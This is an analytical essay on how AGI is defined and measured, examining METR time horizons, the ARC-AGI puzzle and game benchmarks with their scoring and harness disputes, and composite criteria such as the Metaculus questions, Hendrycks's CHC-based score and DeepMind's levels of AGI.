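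Results from inside AI companies suggest that ordinary work is harder for models than METR's tasks. Naam calculates from company data that models reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's figures are in hours, partly because it times skilled people who are new to the project. Naam notes that an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times faster, so a 9-minute job at Google could count as 90 minutes on METR's scale. He thinks the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

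TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's own estimates for October 2026. Agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. They did best at monitoring training runs, where they completed 79 per cent of tasks, but completed only 25 per cent when writing software for running finished models. A critic would find tasks that agents cannot do even in the kind of work AI companies have concentrated on, although agents are improving so quickly that any particular example might not last long.

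People fail at long tasks too, and METR's method partly hides this. For most tasks, it calculates the human time only from successful attempts, so a task that half the people failed can still be listed as one that takes a person eight hours. To compare reliability fairly, examiners would have to count the human failures as well. If experienced programmers finish a job correctly in 60 of 100 attempts and a model does so in 55, the critic hasn't found a task that people can do and the model cannot. She has found one if the programmers succeed in 98 attempts and the model in 80, a difference large enough for an employer to notice soon.

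## The ARC puzzles, made to be easy for people and hard for machines

A critic looking for tasks that people can do and a system can't has to guess where the system is weak. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) suggests where to look by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. To measure this, Chollet released a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since published two harder versions.

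### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one has played 200 games and the other 20,000. Most people would say that the one who needed fewer games has more talent. Machines can differ far more in how they reach the same skill, because engineers can give a program almost any skill by building in knowledge (Chollet calls this "priors") or supplying enough practice ("experience"). He points out that a system with unlimited amounts of either can be very good at any number of tasks and still barely cope with a new one. A high score is therefore weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much knowledge was built in and how much practice the system had.

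His full definition averages over many tasks, but for one task that a system learns to a given standard it comes roughly to

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already seen. Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real language model, so Chollet tried to design puzzles that keep priors and experience small and similar for everyone. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and collide, or that one shape can be inside another. They contain no words or cultural symbols, so having read an encyclopaedia shouldn't help. Each puzzle also has its own rule, so practice on the others should help only a little.

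*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right, since an old judge may learn new games slowly and still reason better about a difficult case than a teenager who learns them right away. ARC can therefore measure an important part of general intelligence without measuring all of it.

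### A grid puzzle

In ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the left-hand grid of each pair into the right-hand one. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists several typical rules, such as removing everything except the largest shape. In such a puzzle, the left-hand grid of the first pair might contain a blue shape of nine cells and a red one of four, and the right-hand grid only the blue shape. In the next pair, the red shape is larger and the blue one disappears. The solver has to see that the rule depends on size, not colour, then draw the right output for a new grid. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, usually with two attempts at each.

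People spend about 30 seconds on one of these puzzles and about five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025. Each of the newer puzzles combines several rules. More than 400 people tried them in person, and the foundation dropped any evaluation puzzle that fewer than two of them solved, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, claimed that people could solve every puzzle, which doesn't mean that each person could solve them all.

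### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the aim. The game labelled tu93, for instance, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys to see what moves, find out what the guards do, and work out where to go. The game has nine levels, and the later ones rely on what the player learned in earlier ones.

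The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. If a typical successful human completes a level in *h* moves and the system takes *a*, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system that needs 20 moves where people need 10 gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, and a system cannot score above 100 per cent on any game. Only moves count, so the time a system takes between them does not affect its score.

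The designers also tested the levels against a trivial program, much as ELIZA served as a control for the Turing test. The program pressed keys at random, up to a million times, and the designers aimed to reject any level that it would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. They made exceptions for opening levels, which serve as tutorials.

### What "100 per cent solvable" means

The foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. To establish this, it paid more than 450 members of the public to play in a San Francisco test centre. About ten people tried each game once, with roughly 20 minutes to finish, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them completed every level. This is a loose filter, because a game that each person had only a one-in-five chance of completing would still have a 62 per cent chance of being kept.

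ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports how people did on the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. The figures add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent, and only six games had a success rate above 50 per cent. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48 per cent. Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90 per cent is much too high. The private games, on which ARC Prize tests AI systems, are even harder.

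Some players probably failed because they didn't try hard. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within about six minutes, and completing a game earned a player only five dollars. But the test compares systems with the median among people who completed the level, so a system that scores 100 per cent has done better than the average member of the public.

The online post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and the machines' scores "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to produce it. The complaint is fair about the slogan, because humans get credit for any game that two people can complete, while each machine is scored on its own efficiency. But if OpenAI's estimate is about right, the gap at launch was still enormous on a common scale. By that estimate, the average person would have scored 48 per cent on the public games,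 while the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent on the private ones.

In April 2026 the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median, because it had found a game in which one unlucky early choice could spoil a player's score however well they played afterwards. People would have accepted this reason before seeing any results. The change made the test slightly easier for machines.

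### How quickly the scores rose

| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Search through hand-written rules | About 20% | Not reported |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Winning technique in the foundation's contest | 53.5% | Not reported |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | Not reported |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% | Not reported |
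| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | Not reported |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| ARC-AGI-3 | By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
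| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, common harness | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |

For five years, making language models larger did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with models such as o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. The foundation considers this its puzzles' main success, because they detected a change that other tests missed.

It also argues that practice later inflated the scores. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as grids of digits with no explanation, yet it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. Its training had evidently included ARC data. A company can go much further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles in the test are new to the model.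 The score doesn't account for this enormous amount of experience, which belongs in the denominator of Chollet's measure of intelligence.

Cognizant's AI laboratory trained a model only on ARC puzzles, and it solves about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The model has 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A program by Case and Danger, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solves 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with no neural network at all, for a fraction of a cent each. These systems serve as controls, and they support the objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. When a general-purpose model does well on ARC, the score alone can't show whether it has learned to learn or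 has had the same kind of practice as Cognizant's model.

The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games differ from the public ones, but a company can still train a model on games in the same general style. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the model improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. Astra came out after Opus 5, so the same doubt applies to it.

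### Astra's two scores

The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses on the same 55 private games. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide what to write in the notes it carries from move to move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and when the record of the game grows long it condenses the older part, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

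| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The famous 99.9 per cent is Astra's best score from the six runs with the adapter. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. With the adapter, it scored nearly as well with no reasoning effort as with a great deal, so its main difficulty under the Standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had already worked out.

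OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and a few brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

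Chollet responded that testers may use general settings available to every customer, but not a harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Good evidence supports this distinction. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0 on another. The researchers had apparently supplied a strategy that suited only some games. OpenAI's settings contain no strategy for any game, and with them Astra succeeded on almost all the private ones.

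The fair figure for comparing Astra with other models is 62.7 per cent, because it came from the Standard harness, as did Sol's 7.8 per cent. Many reports compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 per cent instead, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out while admitting that TNW did so too. Astra's gain over Sol on the same harness is still huge.

The 99.9 per cent score is the better evidence of what customers can do with Astra. TNW objects that the score came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But any developer can turn on the same settings, so the distinction matters less here than it would for the Duke harness.

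It is harder to say which score bears on whether Astra is AGI. The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and by that rule Astra falls short. But the people in San Francisco kept their train of thought from one move to the next. If they had lost it after every move and could rely only on their notes, many of them would surely have done worse. The adapter gives Astra conditions closer to theirs, so the comparison is fairer. The lower score does show that Astra is weak at deciding what to write down, which a nurse has to do well when she hands over a ward, but the foundation hasn't measured how well people do it.

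With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected machines to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra's notes help explain the result. In one game, it described the scene in its own shorthand, writing entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms.

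Astra was much less cost-efficient than people. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition concerns experience, not money, so the number of moves is the more relevant measure. But it reflects only the experience a system gains during the test, not any practice on similar games that its makers gave it beforehand.

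### Replacing a version that machines have beaten

To revise a test fairly, its makers have to say what the old version missed, and the foundation has a good record of doing so. It introduced ARC-AGI-2 to test longer chains of reasoning, and ARC-AGI-3 to test whether a system can explore, work out a goal and plan, which a puzzle with all its information on the page doesn't require. It released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, four months after ARC-AGI-2. The best commercial model had scored only 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 that May, so the foundation can't have begun the third version because machines had beaten the second.

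ARC Prize also says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. When Astra came close to one, the foundation called it "meaningful progress towards generalization" and declined to call it AGI. That is consistent with its earlier statement, so the foundation did not go back on a promise.

It is less careful about failure. When it published the human results in the spring, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A failure can in principle settle the matter, even though a success can't. But the low scores at the time came from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning, and Sol's later improvement shows that such scores partly measured the harness. They were therefore weaker evidence against AGI than "receipt" implies.

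### Choosing puzzles because machines fail them

The foundation wants its puzzles to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and choosing puzzles this way biases the sample. Suppose people can easily solve 1,000 puzzles and a system can solve 950 of them. If a designer builds a test from the other 50, the system will score zero. That score is accurate, but it is a very poor measure of how the system compares with people.

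The published selection rules for ARC-AGI-3 partly reduce this problem. They exclude games that people can't complete or that random play can win, and they don't list a leading model's win as a reason to exclude a game. But the designers chose the format, games without instructions, with machines' weaknesses in mind.

Chollet's position offers an answer to this. The foundation says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and accepts that this gap keeps changing. A test of that gap has to use tasks on which AI still falls short of people. The important result is then how quickly systems catch up. In Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet says that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in under six months. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 had taken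 14 months to rise from 3 to 90 per cent, and progress on ARC-AGI-1 had taken years.

This is a good answer if the question is whether AI is improving at things it used to do badly. But it doesn't make the score a good estimate of how close AI is to people overall, because a system could close one gap after another without anyone knowing how many remain. The speed of improvement is also hard to interpret, since companies now know about each new version and have a strong incentive to train for it. Private tests like Witness would help, as would a score on games that designers chose only because people can learn them, regardless of what machines find difficult.

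### A series with no last test

If a new version always follows a beaten one, the series can only ever show that a system isn't AGI. Mike Knoop, another co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote after Astra's results that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". A reader could reasonably ask what evidence would be enough.

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, the series should end when designers try seriously to find something that people learn easily and the system doesn't, and fail. This is the missing-task criterion applied to learning. The foundation has the means for such a search, since its studio produced 414 candidate games for ARC-AGI-3 and tested them all on people. It could make several hundred more in varied formats, keep those that most people can complete, and announce beforehand what share a system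 must learn on first contact for the search to count as a failure.

ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and is now considering how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Both are worth measuring, but a member of the public can't improve an AI system in a 20-minute test session, and few people ever invent anything important. A machine that failed such a test might still be able to learn every skill that an ordinary person can. The foundation could avoid this problem by testing kinds of innovation that most people manage without training, such as making up a game for two children with a ball and a wall. Otherwise the next version will test for something beyond the human ability that Chollet set out to measure in 2019.

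## Task lists and ability scores

The ARC games test how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar, which is only one part of general intelligence. Other criteria are meant to cover more by combining several tasks in a list or several abilities in a score. Their designers have to choose the tasks or abilities and decide how to combine the results. The method of combining them can determine whether a system qualifies, even when nobody disputes the results.

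### Coffee and a university degree

Steve Wozniak's coffee test has only one task. A robot must make coffee in a stranger's home, using the machine it finds there. Making coffee in its developer's laboratory wouldn't count, even if it did so every day. The test is meant to be general because every home is different, so the robot has to find the kitchen, work out an unfamiliar machine, and search for the filters and cups.

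Astra's published results have no bearing on this test, which requires a robot. The AGI Society lists evaluations of Astra in reasoning, computer use, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and none of them requires one. Even a robot that passed the test might be narrow, because a company could train it in ten thousand kitchens and teach it nothing else.

Goertzel's robot student test covers more. To pass, a robot must enrol at a university, take the same classes as the other students, and earn a degree. This requires it to study several subjects over several years and do many kinds of work besides exams.

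The test assumes that a student arrives knowing little of the course, but a language model has usually been trained on the textbooks already. Chen and his colleagues credit current models with PhD-level problem-solving, so these models could probably pass many of the exams. Clerk, the imaginary office system, might therefore earn a degree in accounting without learning anything during the four years. The university could prevent this by teaching a subject that its staff invented after the system's training ended.

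### The Metaculus composites

Forecasters need questions with a definite answer, so two well-known questions on the site Metaculus each defined AGI by four measurable tasks, all of which a system had to do.

| Kind of task | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour test with hostile judges, using text, images and audio |
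| Language or knowledge | Score 90 per cent on sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve | Score 75 per cent in every subject of a broad question set, and 90 per cent on average |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | Solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games or handling objects | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

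The tasks have little in common, so passing all of them is supposed to show generality. The weaker version also required a unified system, one that could, for instance, explain its answer to a mathematics problem, so that engineers couldn't pass by joining four programs together.

Current models have probably met much of the weaker version. GPT-4.5 passed the standard Turing test in San Diego, and models with gold-medal results at olympiads should find SAT mathematics easy. But the SAT task requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't check this. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest, but don't prove, that it could learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger version is further off. The longest conversations in the Finnish experiment lasted 100 minutes, in text only, and the judges weren't experts.

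Requiring all four tasks gives the hardest one great influence over the forecast. Suppose that by some date a system has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the first three conditions in the stronger version, but only a 30 per cent chance of assembling the Ferrari. If these chances are independent, it has a 22 per cent chance of meeting all four. Even if the first three were certain, this would rise only to 30 per cent. The forecast therefore depends mostly on robotics, although the question appears to be about general intelligence. Barnett, who wrote the stronger version, later replaced it with the adversarial conversation test, which doesn't require a model car.

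### From "Nano AGI" to "Impossible AGI"

An informal list from 2022 gives each of 18 definitions of AGI its own name, so that people who expect the same future don't argue about when AGI will arrive merely because they define it differently.

A "Nano AGI" beats random guessing on a multiple-choice test that it didn't train on. A "Truck AGI" can drive a truck across America, and a "Book AGI" can write a bestseller of at least 200 pages from a short prompt. A "Hyperhuman AGI" can do anything that any human can do with a computer, which is close to the strict missing-task criterion. No machine can qualify as an "Impossible AGI", but the label is useful because people who would reject every machine can use it to say so openly.

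The definitions at the bottom of the list require very little generality. One asks only for average human performance on two tests designed for people and absent from the training data. Under a literal reading, the simple program that passed IQ tests in 2003 would qualify, since it had no training data. Language models also easily meet these early definitions, and their olympiad medals suggest that they meet one based on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

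The middle of the list has no clear order, even though the list looks like a ranking. A system that can drive a truck across America might be unable to write a sentence, and one that can write a bestseller might be unable to drive. The names can prevent a misunderstanding, but they don't show how far a system has progressed.

### Eight tasks out of ten

In 2022 Marcus proposed five tasks for an AI system: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning written mathematical proofs into symbolic form. He later said that untrained people could do only three of these, which he took as evidence that researchers in 2022 expected AGI to do more than beat ordinary people.

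Marcus's later list with Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, drops the cooking task and keeps the other four. It adds writing short biographies without inventing facts, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and learning almost any new video game within hours. The last three tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, all with little human help. Marcus and Brundage count success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

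Competent people can do seven of these tasks, though some of them require professional training. The threshold is eight, so a system that did all seven would also have to produce prizewinning work of some kind. Hardly any human could meet that threshold. It is reasonable if the list is only meant to provide strong evidence of generality, because a system can be general without meeting it. It would be far too demanding as a requirement for every AGI.

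The evidence on Astra is mixed. Its success at unfamiliar ARC games is some evidence that it could do the video-game task, though those games are simpler than most commercial ones. Its help in formalising the proposed Navier–Stokes proof isn't enough for the task on proofs, which requires a system that can formalise proofs in general. The proof, which the AGI Society says still needs independent scrutiny, might count towards the discovery task, but only for the internal model that produced it. For the tasks on books and screenplays, Marcus and Brundage would need judges to decide what "calibre" means.

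### Ten abilities from psychology

A list of tasks shows what a system did but not what else it can do. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. Measuring abilities may therefore help predict performance on tasks outside the test, but the examiner no longer has a clear definition of which tasks count.

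*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model of human intelligence. Psychologists built the model over decades by giving people many tests and grouping the tests that the same people tend to do well on. The model has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

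Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of what it tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science and history | 8 | 9 |
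| Reading and writing | Finding a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unfamiliar rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list just given | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
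| Visual processing | Matching a rotated shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading or reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models. Anyone can grade a newer model, since the definition specifies tasks and doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions. But two graders may disagree, and a company has a reason to grade its own model generously.

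The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and plenty of graduates would miss both. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a degree. A typical graduate would probably score less than 100 per cent, so GPT-5, which scored 57 per cent, was probably less than 43 points behind ordinary educated people.

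### Levels of performance and generality

DeepMind's Levels of AGI scheme, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out in *Position*, gives a system two separate ratings, one for how well it performs and one for how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
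| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Several rival definitions of AGI correspond to different levels. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition with Emerging AGI, and the definition in OpenAI's charter with Exceptional AGI. People who disagree about whether ChatGPT was AGI might agree that it was Emerging but not yet Competent.

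Rating a system is less exact than the percentiles suggest. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert partly because it made better images than most people could draw. But an Expert system must match the 90th percentile of people with the relevant skill, and most people aren't illustrators. Morris and colleagues do describe their ratings as approximate and say that clear ones would need a standard set of tasks.

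Whether a system counts as general also depends on how many tasks it has to master, which Morris and colleagues left open. Their definition of Competent AGI requires the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, but elsewhere they expect the required share of tasks to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent. A system that succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks would meet the ordinary meaning of "most" but not the higher requirement.

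*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) develops the DeepMind approach with a list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

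Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier measures cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Each system would then get a profile showing what percentage of these people it beats on each faculty. The profiles they published are for imaginary systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties. Google launched a public competition to design tests for five abilities, according to its *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

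### How the rule of combination decides the verdict

Suppose one system scores 60 in all ten domains. Another scores 100 in six domains and 0 in the other four. An examiner could combine the scores in several ways:

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

minimum = the lowest of the ten scores

| Rule | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 |
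| Geometric mean | 60 | 0 |
| Minimum | 60 | 0 |
| Domains with a score of at least 70 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With a pass mark of 50, both systems pass on the arithmetic mean, but only the even system passes on the geometric mean or the minimum. If the examiner instead requires a score of 70 in most domains, only the uneven system passes. Someone who knows the scores in advance can favour either system by choosing the rule.

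Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that great skill at mathematics can't make up for a complete lack of memory. He uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and lower values penalise weak domains still more. For the uneven system, *p* = ½ gives 36. Fourati's overall measure averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. (He used an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.)

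These lower scores reflect a real weakness, but they also depend on an awkward choice about how to handle zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16. Using 1 per cent instead would give about 39, although no practical test could distinguish a system with 1 per cent of an ability from one with none.

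He supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24 per cent is close to its scores of 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. That is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and a system could do that with no long-term memory.

A verdict can also change when someone quietly drops the requirement for breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It concludes that only a performance-based definition supports the claim and that the psychometric one does not. Like the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, the claim compares AI with a well-educated adult, but it requires only "many" tasks instead of all ten domains.

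### Whether the weights have a reason

Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the domains equally to prioritise breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. Breadth is a reason to include many domains, but it isn't a reason to count speed as much as reasoning. Some weights within the domains are even harder to defend. For example, inferring a hidden rule from feedback is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse quickly.

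The CHC model can't supply the weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one version of the model has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the model but gives sensorimotor ability half of its score for generality, so a system without a body could never score above 50 per cent.

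Moderate changes make less difference. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. Removing the speed domain raises GPT-5's score from 57 to 60. The 16-ability version treats memory storage and retrieval as one ability, though later versions separate them. Combining the two into one domain would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 61.

The weights matter when people use the score to say how close AGI is, but they don't affect whether a system officially qualifies as AGI, which requires a score of 100. If every domain has some weight and none can score above 100, the arithmetic mean reaches 100 only when every domain does.

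Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, say that the framework puts AI about halfway to AGI and that most of the remaining work is ordinary research and engineering. In the same paper, Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. A straight line through the two published scores, 27 and 57, would reach 95 in about September 2028. But none of that rise came from memory storage, and a system needs at least half the memory storage points to reach 95. So although AI has about half the points, the remaining work may be far from half of the total.

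### Human abilities go together

People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, so a person's average score helps predict how they will do on tasks outside the test. Fourati argues that machines' abilities can be far more uneven, so their averages may hide a complete lack of some essential ability. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage.

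Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many abilities of AI models improve together as the computing power used in training increases. This suggests that models better at mathematics will often be better at reading too. But it is only a partial answer, because abilities can improve together across models while each model remains better at some than at others, and an ability that every model lacks can't be part of this pattern.

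Correlation also matters for the human standard, because it affects how many people score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be one in eleven. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample, but this is true only for each faculty separately, not for all ten together.

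Rules that heavily penalise any serious weakness have an even more awkward result when applied to people. A person who has been deaf from birth may score close to zero for auditory processing, and taking the lowest domain score would put their intelligence near zero too. They might also fail the 100 per cent standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, however capable they were otherwise. Not every domain is essential, so it would make more sense to require a minimum score in reasoning and learning, and to let a system take in information through whichever senses it has.

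Memory is a harder case. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system without long-term storage to a person with amnesia, and say it would be functionally impaired even with a total score of 90. That seems right, but people with severe amnesia can still reason well, and few of us would say they had lost their general intelligence. The comparison is a strong reason to doubt that such a system could do most people's jobs, but a weaker one for denying that it is intelligent.

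### When a list becomes a training target

Once a list is public, companies can train for it. Marcus warned in 2023 that models often beat benchmarks by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, and that nobody outside a company knows which answers were in the training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions and asking similar but distinct ones. They treat success on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient for success at the task. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Burnell and colleagues want private questions and independent auditors.

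Rephrasing the questions catches a model that has memorised an answer, but not one that has practised the same type of puzzle, as models did with ARC. New types of task are better protection, but they make scores from different years harder to compare unless the examiners also give the new tasks to older systems.

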